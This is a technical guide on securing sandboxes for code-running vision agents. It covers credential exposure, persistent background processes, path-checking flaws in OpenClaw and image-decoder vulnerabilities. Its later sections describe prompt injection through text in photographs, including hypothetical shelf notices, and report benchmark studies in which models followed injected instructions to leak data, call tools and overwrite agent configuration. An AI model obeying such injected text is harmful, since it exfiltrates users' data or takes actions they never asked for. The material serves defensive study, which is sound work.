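A credential is a password, key or token that proves a program may use a service. It is often more valuable to an attacker than the input image, because it may give access to many other files and is short enough to leak through a channel that carries little data.

Environment variables are one common source of credentials. Unlike a subprocess, a Docker container receives only the variables that the host passes to it or that a developer stored in the container image, so a key in a container is usually there to let the code call a service. Luo and colleagues run whole agents inside their containers, and these agents need some form of credential to call commercial models. Model-written code could probably read that credential unless the researchers hid it.

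Mounted folders can also expose credentials, because a read-only mount stops code from changing a key but not from reading it. If a developer mounts a home folder to make one photograph available, the code may also find saved logins for cloud tools. The most dangerous item to mount is Docker's control socket, a file through which programs send Docker commands. Code with access to it can usually take control of the host, even through a read-only mount, because sending a command does not count as changing the file.

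Cloud identities are easier to overlook because no file or variable has to contain a key. On AWS, a customer can attach a role, which is a set of permissions, to a virtual machine. Programs on the machine can then get temporary credentials for the role from a local metadata service. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that code in AgentCore's interpreter could get the role's credentials this way.

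In February 2026, AWS began requiring newly deployed agents to obtain a session token before they query the metadata service. This helps protect agents that an attacker can trick into making a single web request. For a code interpreter, the role's permissions matter more than the token requirement, which, as Unit 42 notes, adds little because a program that can run freely can request the token too.

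These permissions were often much too broad. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read all S3 storage in the customer's account, fully access its DynamoDB databases, and retrieve every password and key in its Secrets Manager. In a test account, the researchers used the interpreter's role to extract invented customer records and access keys through DNS lookups. Several parts of AgentCore can share one role, so a developer may also give the interpreter permissions that only another part needs.

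The price-tag program needs no role, because the host supplies the photograph and collects the crop. If the code has to fetch images itself, its role should let it read only the current task's folder. A temporary web address that works for a single file gives even less access. AWS uses such addresses for the interpreter's own logs, and Unit 42 found that the one visible to the code allowed uploads only to a specific location.

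Another remedy is to keep the credentials on the host and give the agent a few functions instead. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plays visual games in a container "without access to environment credentials", which probably means credentials for the game environment rather than environment variables. A controller on the host holds the connection to the game and stores every picture in its original form. The agent can call the controller to enlarge part of a picture, read pixel values or make a move, but it has no command line and no direct access to files.

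Han and colleagues also tested this design on still images, using 39 questions about mazes and tangled lines. Accuracy rose from 41.0% with a single look at the picture to 63.2% with the inspection functions. Like the gain from Anthropic's zoom tool, this improvement required no model-written code. When a task requires the model to write its own Python, the host can apply the same principle by making authenticated requests itself and giving the sandbox only the results.

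### What a run leaves behind

Some side effects do no harm until a later program runs. A session keeps its variables, and with them any marks drawn on the input image, but other changes can outlast the Python process:

| Left behind | Possible effect on later programs | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | They read an old crop or another user's image | Deleting the folder |
| Background processes | Files change while they work | Ending the container |
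| Altered Python modules | A library returns wrong results or runs hostile code | A fresh container; a read-only filesystem prevents the change |
| Data on a shared server | Another account receives it | Clean-up on that server |

Data that sandboxed code writes to a shared server remains there after the sandbox ends. On ChatGPT's package server, the data stayed available to other accounts because it was stored outside the containers.

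Park studied the other three kinds in ChatGPT's Data Analyst. Each conversation that needed code or a file upload got a container. A small web server inside the container accepted files and programs from OpenAI's systems. The code ran in a Jupyter session, the kind of Python session that notebooks use. Uploaded and generated files were kept in the same folder.

Park's main finding was that a malicious prompt could make ChatGPT start a background process that kept running after the original program had finished. The process monitored the shared folder for Word and Excel documents and replaced the links in them. In the demonstration, a user uploaded a document, had ChatGPT update it, and got it back with links to a different address. The process stopped when the session ended, but sessions could last several hours, and every document the user added during that time was at risk.

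A similar process could affect a vision agent by replacing every enlarged crop in the output folder. The model would then read the wrong price even though each of its programs was correct. Checking each program before it ran would not detect the change, because the later programs would contain nothing suspicious. A read-only mount would protect the input photograph but not the crops.

Park also warns that an attacker could tamper with the web server's Python modules and interfere with the messages between the sandbox and OpenAI's systems. The model's code ran under a limited account and could not open the server's folder, but the server loaded Python modules from an environment it shared with the code. The evidence for this risk is weaker than for the background process, because the study mainly lists the components at risk and does not demonstrate an attack that steals data.

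The study also describes an Excel file with a link in one cell that caused an error in June 2024. The error passed from the Python session through the web server to OpenAI's systems, and the user saw only a generic message. When Park uploaded the same file in December 2024, ChatGPT handled the error normally, which suggests OpenAI had fixed the problem. The test showed that an uploaded file could disrupt components outside the Python session, but not that it could steal data.

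OpenAI has since closed the lookup path and retired the shared package server. Both cases show that the sandbox was less isolated than Park's description of blocked internet access implied. It is unclear whether OpenAI has also restricted background processes or protected the modules. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park's shorter account of the research, recommends disabling background processes or limiting them to specific operations, tightening file permissions and checking files for unexpected changes.

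A read-only filesystem protects installed libraries, but Python may also load modules from the directory in which a program starts, which is the scratch directory in the earlier Docker command. If the host reuses that directory for several programs, Python can load a leftover file instead of a library with the same name. This can happen by accident, for example when one program saves a helper file as "statistics.py" and the next tries to import Python's own statistics module. The host can prevent this by starting Python in isolated mode, with the option "-I".

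### A new session for every task

*S1-VL* limits the state left behind by giving each task its own session and destroying it afterwards. The model has at most eight turns, and each program can run for up to 60 seconds, so the programs run for at most eight minutes in total. The session lasts somewhat longer because the model also needs time to write, but a background process would normally have much less time to do harm than in a ChatGPT session of several hours.

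How much this removes depends on what the system destroys. Ending only the Python session would clear the variables, but files could remain, and a detached process could keep running if the container stayed active. The prompt for *S1-VL* names the same folder for temporary images in every task, and the paper doesn't specify whether each task has its own copy. If several tasks shared the folder, one could read or overwrite another's crops. A developer who reuses the design should delete the whole container and its writable folders, which also ends any background process.

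If the host destroys the sandbox after each question, a second question about the same photograph requires loading the libraries again, and the earlier variables are gone. The host can keep the original image and any useful crops outside the sandbox and mount them read-only in the next container. The model can then reuse those crops, while leftover processes and altered modules disappear with the old container. The host should keep only the files that the next question needs, because a crop altered by a faulty or hostile program will still be wrong in a new sandbox.

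## Returning results to the model

When the price-tag program ends, the enlarged crop is only a file in the scratch directory. The model receives only the text and images that the host adds to its conversation, so the host must collect and convert the program's output. Because the host does this outside the sandbox, with its own access to files, a mistake here can undo the code's isolation.

### Printed text, figures and new files

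Printed text is the easiest result to return. In DeepEyesV2, Hong and colleagues send the model a message after each program runs, with its standard output (what it printed), its standard error (warnings and error reports) and any images. Labeling the two text streams separately helps the model, because a library can write a warning to standard error even when the program succeeds. The host should also limit the length of the text and mark where it was cut, because a program that prints every pixel value of the shop photograph would produce 36 million numbers.

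Figures need extra handling because a program normally displays a matplotlib figure by calling `plt.show()`, which opens a window that no one would see in the sandbox. In CodeV, Hou and colleagues intercept this call, capture the figure as an image and return it to the model. DeepEyesV2 also returns figures that a program shows this way.

Showing an image in a matplotlib figure can reduce its resolution. By default, a figure measures 640 by 480 pixels, including margins. If the program showed its crop of the price tag in such a figure, the digits would be about 50 pixels tall, compared with 96 in the saved file. If it showed the whole shop photograph, they would be three pixels tall.

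CodeV's sandbox tracks new files in its workspace and treats each one as a possible result. CodeV still prompts the model to save each processed image and print its filename, as Thyme-style programs do. In one example, the model crops a pair of slippers from a photograph of a boat, doubles the size of the crop, saves it as "processed_1.jpg" and prints that name. Tracking catches files whose names the program didn't print, but it can also pick up temporary files. A printed name identifies the intended result, if the host can trust the name.

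### A register of images

In VLM-in-Sandbox, Yang and colleagues separate creating an image from showing it to the model. Their register lists each input and generated image with its identifier, file location and source images. The model can read these entries as text, but to see an image it must issue a "promote" command that puts the image in one of two slots. The "focus" slot holds the main view, and "aux" holds a supporting one, such as the wider scene around a crop.

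Before each reply, the host rebuilds the model's input from the task, the last three turns, a text summary of older turns, the register and the promoted images. Other generated images stay on disk, and the model can promote them later, so failed attempts add little to the input. In an example that asks about a colour, the model produces several colour masks (images that mark the pixels of one colour), promotes only a combined view, and answers "yellow".

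The selection reduced token use by 12 to 52%, depending on the model, compared with a sandbox that kept every image in the conversation. Out of 6,350 answers with GPT-4.1-mini, it corrected 302 that the simpler sandbox got wrong, but got 142 wrong that the simpler sandbox got right. In a controlled comparison on 1,260 examples, the full method used 18.6% fewer tokens than a version that automatically showed and kept every image.

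A register also improves security, because the model supplies an image's identifier and the host looks up the location in its own table. The host still has to check each file before registering it. Yang and colleagues' system reloads a promoted picture from disk, where it could have changed since registration, so the host should also compare the file with a stored hash before showing it.

### What can go wrong with a printed path

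A container has a different file system from its host. In the earlier Docker example, the program saves its crop as "/scratch/tag.png", which is "/jobs/41/scratch/tag.png" on the host. If the host opens the path as printed, it will find no file, or an unrelated one with the same name.

The serious problem is a printed path that leads to a file the sandboxed code cannot read. Suppose another customer's photograph is stored under "/jobs/42/input". The container for job 41 has no access to that folder, but its code can print any text, including the photograph's path. If the host opens whatever path the program prints, it will use its own permissions to load the photograph and pass it to the model. Security engineers call such a host a confused deputy, a program that uses its greater access on behalf of someone who lacks it. The container, the read-only mount and the blocked network do not prevent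 this leak, even when they all work as intended.

Symbolic links create the same risk even when the printed name looks harmless. A file called "tag.png" in the scratch directory may be a link to somewhere else, and the host will follow it through its own file system unless it checks for links first.

### The missing check in OpenClaw

A related flaw affected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. OSV's *GHSA-9f72-qcpw-2hxc* (2026), a copy of the advisory in GitHub's database, describes the optional setting `tools.fs.workspaceOnly`, which confines file tools to the agent's workspace. OpenClaw also loads images automatically when the prompt mentions their paths. This loader did not apply the setting, so text in a prompt could make it read an image outside the workspace and pass that image to the model.

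The flaw required four conditions:

- The operator had enabled sandbox mode.
- The operator had turned on the workspace limit, which is off by default.
- The sandbox could reach a mounted folder outside the workspace, such as "/agent".
- The agent used a model that accepts images, with automatic loading active.

Versions up to 2026.2.23 were affected, and version 2026.2.24 contains the fix. The advisory rates the severity as high (8.9 out of 10). However, the sandbox could already reach the folder, so the loader bypassed a rule for file tools but did not escape the sandbox.

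The same check was missing elsewhere in OpenClaw. GCVE's *GHSA-q6qf-4p5j-r25g* (2026) covers the flaw in the agent's image tool, and developers fixed it by checking the location before loading any data. According to VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.23*, an attacker could use this flaw to send restricted images out through requests to the model's provider. NixOS's *CVE-2026-35658* lists another case where the image tool ignored the limit. The fix, described in GCVE's *GHSA-cfp9-w5v9-3q4h* (2026), gives the image tool the same file policy as the other tools.

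A fourth flaw is closer to the printed-path problem. According to GitLab's advisory database, OpenClaw's web chat could take a media path from a tool's output, read that file on the host and add its contents to the chat. The file had to have an audio-like extension, be below a size limit and be readable by OpenClaw's own process. OSV's *GHSA-gfg9-5357-hv4c* (2026) lists 2026.4.15 as the first fixed version.

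| Component | Where the check was missing | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| Image tool | Paths to mounted folders | Before 2026.2.23 |
| Automatic image loader | Paths mentioned in the prompt | Up to 2026.2.23 |
| Image tool, second flaw | Paths to mounted folders | Before 2026.3.2 |
| Audio in web chat | Media paths from the agent or its tools | Up to 2026.4.14 |

A host is less likely to repeat this pattern if every feature that opens a file calls the same checking function, because a developer who adds a new way to load images can easily forget to write a separate check for it.

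### Loading an artifact safely

Before the host shows the model a file from the sandbox, it should take five steps:

1. Resolve the path. Translate the program's path into the host's version, then work out the full location, including any ".." that moves up a folder and any links.
2. Confirm that the result lies in the task's scratch directory. The comparison has to go folder by folder, because "/jobs/41/scratch-old/tag.png" also begins with the text "/jobs/41/scratch".
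3. Reject links and anything else that is not an ordinary file. A named pipe, for example, looks like a file but can leave the host waiting forever for data.
4. Cap the size and number of files, and check each picture's dimensions before decoding it. On GPT-4.1, a crop the size of the enlarged price tag costs 765 tokens, so a loop that saves 100 of them would add 76,500.
5. Decode the picture in a separate sandbox without network access, and save the pixels as a new file for the model. The program could have written any bytes into "tag.png", including some that exploit a flaw in the decoder.

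Links should be handled in a separate step because real flaws have also involved them. OSV's *GHSA-9mph-4f7v-fmvh* (2026) reports that OpenClaw would follow a link from an agent's profile picture to a file outside the workspace and return that file's contents.

A background process still running in the sandbox could replace a file after the host checks it but before the host opens it. The host can prevent this by stopping the container first. If the session has to continue, the host can instead pause the container or have the kernel check the path while opening the file. Linux 5.6 and later have a system call that opens a file only if its path stays within a given folder and contains no symbolic links. The host should then read from the open file without looking up its name again.

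A host can also ignore printed paths and list the scratch directory itself. It then doesn't need to interpret text from the program, but the directory can still contain links, huge files and corrupt images.

### A safe run with the wrong crop

All of these checks can succeed on a picture of the wrong shelf. An appendix to DeepEyesV2 contains a small example of how this could happen. To illustrate cropping, Hong and colleagues print this line:

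```
cropped = image_1.crop((top, left, right, bottom))
```

Pillow's handbook gives the order as left, upper, right, lower, so the first two names in the line are swapped. The line appears in a list of tool types, not in the model's instructions, so it may never have affected a real run. It would also work if a program had stored the left edge in a variable called "top".

If a program used this order, the result would depend on where the object was. The price tag's box runs from 2600 to 2840 across and 1820 to 1960 down. In the printed order, Pillow would receive (1820, 2600, 2840, 1960), a box whose lower edge is above its upper edge. Since version 9.1.0, Pillow has raised an error for such boxes, which the model can read and correct. Earlier versions returned an empty image.

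For a tag elsewhere in the photograph, swapping the first two coordinates might not cause an error. Suppose the correct box is (1000, 900, 1240, 1040), with the tag in the centre. The swap gives (900, 1000, 1240, 1040), a valid strip of 340 by 40 pixels that contains the bottom ten rows of the tag and none of the digits. The program finishes normally and the host returns a safe image, but the model has to guess the price or notice that the crop is useless. The mistake can also go unnoticed in a test. For example, the red rectangle in the same appendix starts at (50, 50), where the order makes no difference.

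### Correct answers without supporting crops

Hou and colleagues also ran their GPT-4o check of crops on Thyme and CodeV. A crop passed if it clearly showed any object that the question mentioned, and one such crop was enough for a run to count. The results below are percentages of all test questions, not only of those answered correctly:

| Agent | V\*: correct | V\*: correct with a relevant crop | HRBench-4K: correct | HRBench-4K: correct with a relevant crop |
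|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | 76.8 | 1.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 70.1 | 20.1 |
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 73.1 | 24.7 |
| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 76.1 | 33.5 |

DeepEyes and CodeV have the same accuracy on V\*, but CodeV supports far more of its answers with a relevant crop. On HRBench-8K, which has even larger images, the share of CodeV's answers supported by a relevant crop falls to 13.3%, although it answers 71.3% of the questions correctly.

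Hou and colleagues found that Thyme used a tool in fewer than 10% of its runs and often wrote about a "cropped image" without running any code. If it used tools as rarely on V\* alone, most of the crops it did make were probably relevant, despite its low figure.

The test is lenient in some respects. If the question is whether a mailbox is to the left or right of a woman, a crop of the woman alone would pass. A very large crop could pass too. In one run that Hou and colleagues present as unfaithful, the agent's last "crop" covers 73% of the photograph. The person in the question is clearly visible in it, so it would seem to pass under their judge's instructions.

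CodeV also had an advantage because its training rewarded almost exactly what the test measures. During reinforcement learning, a different judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, gave full marks for a picture that clearly showed at least one object from the question. The result shows that such training works, but it probably overstates how much better CodeV's evidence would score by another standard.

### Altering the returned images

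A relevant crop may still have no influence on the answer. To test this on V\*, Hou and colleagues replaced every returned image with a masked picture, random noise or a crop from a different place, or removed it altogether. They then counted how often the agent's behaviour changed. The ranges cover the four kinds of alteration:

| Agent | Changed its reasoning | Changed its later tool use | Changed its answer |
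|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 16.8–39.7% | 2.6–18.3% | 1.0–4.2% |
| DeepEyes | 2.6–6.3% | 0.0–0.5% | 4.7–5.8% |
| CodeV | 79.2–90.1% | 24.1–50.8% | 8.0–9.6% |

CodeV responds to the results it receives. When the returned crop was noise, it changed its later tool use in about half of the examples, for instance by trying another crop, whereas DeepEyes almost never did.

Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its tools, but its answers support a weaker claim, since more than 90% of them stayed the same without a usable crop. They report that CodeV often switched to reasoning in text or answered directly. It could do this because it still had the original image and many V\* questions don't require a crop. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers 75.0% of V\* questions correctly without tools.

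When a crop is spoiled, an unchanged answer is good for the user only if the model could read the price in the original picture. Otherwise, the model should say that it failed to read the tag. Checking whether the answer changes does not distinguish a sound answer from a lucky guess.

### A critic for each crop

Hou and colleagues use their judge only in training and evaluation, so CodeV receives no warning about a bad crop during use. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adds a critic to the loop itself. After each program runs, the same model acts as the critic and receives only the question and the new image, without the reasoning or code behind it. It outputs a verdict on whether the image helps answer the question, with a reason.

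If the critic approves an image, the main agent receives both the image and the verdict. If not, the host discards the image and returns only the verdict, so the agent can correct its crop or go back to the original image. Discarding the image also saves tokens. During reinforcement learning, the reward for using tools depends on the share of calls that ran successfully and produced a helpful image.

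Before training their own agent, Wang and colleagues tested the idea by adding verdicts from a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to two existing agents. Thyme's accuracy rose from 82.7% to 85.8% on V\* and also improved on the five other benchmarks. DeepEyes rose from 84.3% to 86.2% on V\* but fell from 70.4% to 68.1% on HRBench-8K. Some of the gain may have come from the larger model's own reading of the image, because a verdict that explains why a crop is helpful can easily include the colour or number the agent was asked to find.

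FaithEyes avoids this outside help by having the agent judge its own crops. Wang and colleagues report that it matches or exceeds the accuracy of earlier agents, uses tools much more faithfully and costs less to run. But a model that confuses two products when choosing a crop may confuse them again when judging it. The critic can also reject a good crop of a tiny object because it looks blurred, a problem Wang and colleagues address in training. A host that uses such a critic should therefore keep rejected crops in its register for the rest of the task, so that the model can retrieve them.

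## Attacks carried by the image

Read-only access stops code from changing the input image, but whoever made the image can still use crafted bytes to attack the image decoder, or visible text to attack the model.

### Files that grow when decoded

An RGB image of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels has 400 million pixels, which take up 1.2 GB uncompressed at three bytes each. If the picture is one flat colour, a PNG of little more than a megabyte can hold it, so a limit on upload size gives little protection. Pillow's *Limits* gives a maximum image width that implies the library uses four bytes to store each RGB pixel, or 1.6 GB for this image. At that rate, the shop photograph takes 48 MB in Pillow, compared with 36 MB for its pixel values alone.

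According to Pillow's *Image module*, the library issues a warning above 89,478,485 pixels and raises an error above twice that number, so the 20,000-pixel square causes an error before Pillow decodes it. A 13,000-pixel square causes only a warning but takes about 676 MB. Rotating it requires a second copy, and the two together would exceed the 1 GB limit of the container in the earlier example. Pillow's *Security* guide recommends that developers who handle untrusted images treat the warning as an error.

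The model's code can turn off these limits in one line because they are set in Python. A model might do this for a legitimate reason, such as when its first program fails on a large satellite image that a user uploaded. The check also doesn't apply when a program enlarges a picture it has already opened. The container's memory limit is therefore still necessary. A host that expects large images should raise Pillow's limit to a known size instead of removing it.

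Some files use up memory or time even if their stated dimensions are small. Pillow's *12.2.0 (2026-04-01)* (2026) describes a flaw that allowed this in the code for FITS, a format common in astronomy. Pillow decompressed the data in these files without limit, and now reads only as much as the image needs. Other files can make the decoder run for a long time before it reaches any pixels, for example with a very large number of animation frames or text entries, and only limits on time and file size help against those.

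### Memory errors in decoders

Most image decoders are written in C, which does not check whether a program stays within the memory reserved for its data. If the decoder uses a wrong number from a file without checking it, it may write past the end of that memory. This out-of-bounds write usually crashes the process, but an attacker can sometimes use it to run code. An out-of-bounds read can put unrelated memory into the picture, such as part of another customer's image that the same process decoded earlier.

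Pillow can open more than 40 formats, with about 87 C source files of its own and several C libraries. In 2026, its developers fixed these flaws, among others:

| Where the flaw was | What triggers it | Effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSD (Photoshop) decoder, CVE-2026-25990 | A crafted file | Crash, possibly code execution | 12.1.1, February |
| PSD decoder, CVE-2026-42311 | A crafted file | Out-of-bounds write | 12.2.0, April |
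| FITS decoder, CVE-2026-40192 | A crafted file | Memory runs out | 12.2.0, April |
| McIdas (weather satellite) decoder, CVE-2026-54058 | A crafted file | Disclosure of memory, or a crash | 12.3.0, July |
| JPEG 2000 decoder | A file with many tiles | Excessive memory use | 12.3.0, July |
| EPS decoder | A crafted file | A loop that never ends | 12.3.0, July |
| Crop and paste functions | A very large box | Out-of-bounds write | 12.3.0, July |
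| Rank filter, CVE-2026-59197 | A very large filter size | Out-of-bounds write | 12.3.0, July |

The two PSD entries concern the same problem. Coopersmith (2026), in *Pillow 12.1.1 released with fix for CVE-2026-25990*, announced a new check for invalid positions in a file, and Ubuntu's *USN-8047-1* (2026) warned that the flaw might let an attacker run code. The check did not handle numbers large enough to overflow, so Pillow needed a second fix two months later. The JPEG 2000 problem came from an earlier security fix, according to Pillow's *12.3.0 (2026-07-01)* (2026). AlmaLinux's *[ALSA-2026:48021] Important* (2026) shows that this Linux distribution was still delivering some of the July fixes at the end of that month. A host therefore needs to check which Pillow version its container image contains.

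A list of permitted formats would block all six file-based flaws in the table. Pillow identifies a file's format from its first bytes, not its name, so "shop.jpg" may be a PSD file. If the host restricts Pillow to JPEG, PNG and WebP, the other decoders never run. EPS is especially dangerous because Pillow passes EPS files to Ghostscript, a separate program with a long record of security flaws.

Common formats have flaws too. In 2023, attackers exploited an out-of-bounds write in libwebp, the usual library for WebP images (CVE-2023-4863). Version 1.3.2 fixed it, but the Pillow and OpenCV Python packages contained their own copies of the library. Updating the operating system did not fix those copies, so hosts also had to install Pillow 10.0.1 and opencv-python 4.8.1.78.

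The last two flaws in the table depend on the values a program passes to Pillow. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59197* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the rank filter flaw 8.2 out of 10. Inside the sandbox, both flaws matter less than that score suggests, because an attacker who controls the values usually controls the whole program already. They are more serious for a host that offers the model a fixed zoom tool and runs it outside the sandbox, because the model chooses the crop box and an invalid box can corrupt the host's memory. Such a tool should check that the box lies inside the image before it calls Pillow.

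### Decoding before the sandbox exists

Hosts often open an image before the model has written any code. They may read its size for the instructions, turn it upright, remove the location data, or preload it as a Pillow object. Even reading the dimensions runs code specific to the file's format. If the host does this in its own process, a crafted file attacks a program that holds the access key and can read every customer's uploads. The container that would have limited the damage has not started.

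Pillow's security guide lists sandboxing of image processing first among its ten recommendations. For a vision agent, this means decoding the upload in a short-lived intake container with no network access or credentials, under limits on format, pixels, memory and time. The container returns the width, height and raw pixel values. The host can check the size of the pixel data with one multiplication. The shop photograph, for example, must give exactly 4000 × 3000 × 3 = 36,000,000 bytes. If the container returned a compressed image instead, an attacker who had compromised it could use that file to attack the host's decoder.

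The host then writes the pixels into a new PNG, sends it to the model and mounts it read-only for the code, so both work from the same clean file. Converting the file removes crafted bytes and hidden metadata, but not words visible in the picture. A PNG of a photograph is also often several times as large as the original JPEG.

### From a notice on the shelf to a program

Suppose someone tapes a printed notice next to the price tag, addressed to any AI system that reads the photograph. It asks for a program that uploads all available files to a website. A user later photographs the shelf and asks for the price. If the attack works, the model reads the notice and adds an upload to its cropping program. The host extracts that program like any other, and the sandbox runs it. Different defences apply at each step:

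| Step | What the attack needs | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the picture | Text that the model can make out | Blurring the picture; instructions to treat text in it as data |
| The model writes the program | A model that follows the text | Training against injection; a second model that compares the program with the question |
| The host checks the program | Code that passes the scan | A denylist or allowlist |
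| The code runs | Something to take and a way to send it | No network, no credentials, only this task's image |
| The model answers or uses another tool | A person or system that acts on the result | Limits on tools; approval by the user |

In the Docker setup described earlier, the upload fails because the container has no network. Even with a network, the code could read little besides the photograph the user had just taken. The first three defences can lower the chance that hostile code runs, but a host should choose its sandbox settings as if those defences had failed.

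Blurring is a poor defense for a vision agent because users often want it to read small print. The agent's own cropping can also reveal hostile text. For example, a notice in a photo of a shelf may be too small to read in the downscaled image but become legible when the agent's program enlarges that area. The hostile text may therefore reach the model only in the second turn, in an image produced by its own code.

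### Tests on agents that use screens

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text on a screen can redirect an agent. Its 306 cases use imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email service. In each case, the user gives the agent a harmless task, and the page contains an instruction to carry out a malicious one, such as finding a file with bank details and sending it. Three language models judged from the agent's record whether it had attempted the malicious task and whether it had completed it. Their majority verdict agreed with human labels in 98% of cases for attempts and 95% for completed attacks.

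Computer-use agents, which control a whole computer, completed at most 51% of the attacks on any one platform, while browser-use agents, which work only on web pages, completed up to 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a computer-use agent completed 51.3% of the attacks on the messaging service (an imprecise figure, based on 20 successes in 39 runs), 4.4% on Amazon and none on BBC News. The 100% figure is weak evidence about attacks carried by images, because the text of each attack was in the page's HTML code as well as on the screen, so a browser agent could read it without looking at the picture.

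The user's task had a large effect. On the email service, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.67% of the attacks when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but 16.67% when it only had to summarize them. Cao and colleagues think agents are more likely to follow an injected instruction when it resembles the work they are already doing. Reading a price tag is closer to summarizing, which suggests a lower risk, but a vision agent also writes and runs code, so an instruction to run a program may be closer to its normal work than to that of an agent that summarizes email. A warning in the system prompt lowered the attacks' success rate for some combinations of model and platform and raised it for others.

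### Dictating the start of the reply

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models with a stronger attack. The attacker controls only the image and adds one line of text at the top. The line specifies how the reply should begin, so the model can follow it and still answer the user's question, whereas earlier attacks usually described a task and tried to persuade the model to do it. A second language model rewrites the line over up to 50 rounds, with 32 versions per round, using the target model's responses to improve it.

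The tests used 100 questions about scanned documents. In one experiment, the attacker wanted private details that the system prompt told the model to keep secret. In the other, the attack counted only if the model called a particular tool with exactly the right arguments:

| Model | Revealed private details | Made the attacker's tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% |
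| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B-Instruct | 82% | 85% |

On the three commercial models, none of the earlier attacks that Chen and colleagues tried got above 18% in either experiment. The new figures assume an attacker who can query the target up to 1,600 times about the same question, but someone who tapes a notice to a shelf doesn't know what the user will ask. When Chen and colleagues reused a successful line of text on a different image with a different question, tool-call success fell from 47% to 30% for GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% for Gemini. The lower rates are still high for an attacker who can place the same text in many pictures.

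Inconspicuous text sometimes works too. When the text nearly matched the colour of the page, Gemini still made 77% of the tool calls, while Claude and GPT-5.5 made none. When the letters were only eight pixels tall, Gemini made 76%, Claude 7% and GPT-5.5 5%. A person who glances at a picture before uploading it could easily miss such text.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often the attack produced the tool call when the host added a simple defence:

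| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Instruction to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Halving the resolution, then restoring the size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Adding the picture's text as a transcript marked untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

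The transcript protected the three models most evenly, though it did not stop the attack on any of them. A version in which a model removed suspected injections from the transcript did worse on all three. The attacker in these tests did not know about the defences, so one who adapted the text to them would probably succeed more often.

### Tests on agents that run code

The third study covers code execution without images. In *CIBER*, Ba, Li and Li (2026) attacked two code-interpreter agents, OpenInterpreter and OpenCodeInterpreter, with six models and 57,000 test cases. The cases covered 25 risky scenarios, ranging from deleting files to using weak encryption. Each agent ran in a Docker container. After each test, a program inspected the files and processes, because an agent can refuse in words and still run the harmful code.

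Requests that described the code step by step succeeded in 62.5% of cases, plain requests in 55.6%, and finished code snippets in 48.4%. Ba and colleagues present the 14.1-point gap between descriptions and snippets as an advantage of natural language. Plain requests beat snippets by only 7.2 points, so much of the gap came from the detailed steps.

This is further evidence against a host relying on a scan of the code. OpenCodeInterpreter checks the syntax tree for forbidden operations, and in one set of tests its rejection rate was about 37.5% when the model was given code snippets and 14.6% when it was given descriptions. Ba and colleagues suggest that the model copies a snippet in a form the scan can detect, but writes its own version from a description, which the scan may miss. A notice in a photograph can contain a description as easily as a snippet.

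CIBER also reports an average success rate of 71.8% for attacks through tool output. In OpenCodeInterpreter, the researchers replaced the model's program with a malicious one, which tests whether the system stops bad code but not whether the model would have written it. The 65.5% rate in OpenInterpreter is closer to the case of hostile text in a returned crop, because the model had to read the malicious output and produce the code itself.

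None of the three studies tests an agent that writes image-analysis code. VPI-Bench covers agents that operate screens, and CIBER uses only text. Repeat-After-Me uses images, but it counted an attack as failed if the model replied with Python code that called the tool, even though a vision agent's host would run such code. Chen and colleagues also did not test images returned by a tool, which is how many agents receive their crops. They expect the attack to work less well there, because developers train models to give tool results less authority than the user's messages. A vision agent may therefore be more or less vulnerable than these figures suggest. The figures do show that recent models can follow instructions in a picture, which is enough reason to plan for such attacks.

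### What an attacker can still do

Even when the sandbox has no network access and contains no secrets, an attacker can still try to make the model give a false answer. The notice on the shelf could include an instruction to report 0.99 instead of 3.49, and the model could follow it without running any code. A forged price tag would have the same effect. The risk grows when one task combines images from several sources, because text in one image can change the model's answers about the others. For important answers, the host can show the user the crop the answer depends on.

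The answer can also reveal private information. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox does not protect what is in the model's conversation, and in Chen and colleagues' tests the models revealed private details from it in 82 to 100% of cases. This does little harm if only the person concerned sees the answer, but much more if the agent posts it publicly. The system prompt should therefore contain nothing that readers of the answer are not allowed to see.

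An attacker can also waste computing time. *S1-VL* allows one task to run code for up to eight minutes, so 1,000 hostile pictures could occupy a processor core for more than 130 hours. Limits on each program or task don't prevent this, so the host also needs to limit each customer's total computing time.

The agent's other tools are the most serious remaining risk, because they usually work outside the sandbox. Chen and colleagues simulated an OpenClaw agent in a chat channel and tried to make it overwrite one of its own configuration files. Text messages alone succeeded 0% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 32% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding a hostile image raised the rates to 90% and 100%. They then used one of these images on a real OpenClaw agent, which changed the file and later downloaded and ran a malicious script. A sandbox for Python code would not have prevented the file change, because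 the agent made it with its ordinary file-writing tool.

Ba and colleagues propose marking all data from outside tools as untrusted and requiring a safeguard, such as human approval, before that data can become executable code. Applied strictly to a vision agent, this rule would require approval for every crop, because the model writes all its programs after processing an untrusted image. It is more practical to let the code run freely in the sandbox and require approval before the agent sends a message, changes a file or spends money.

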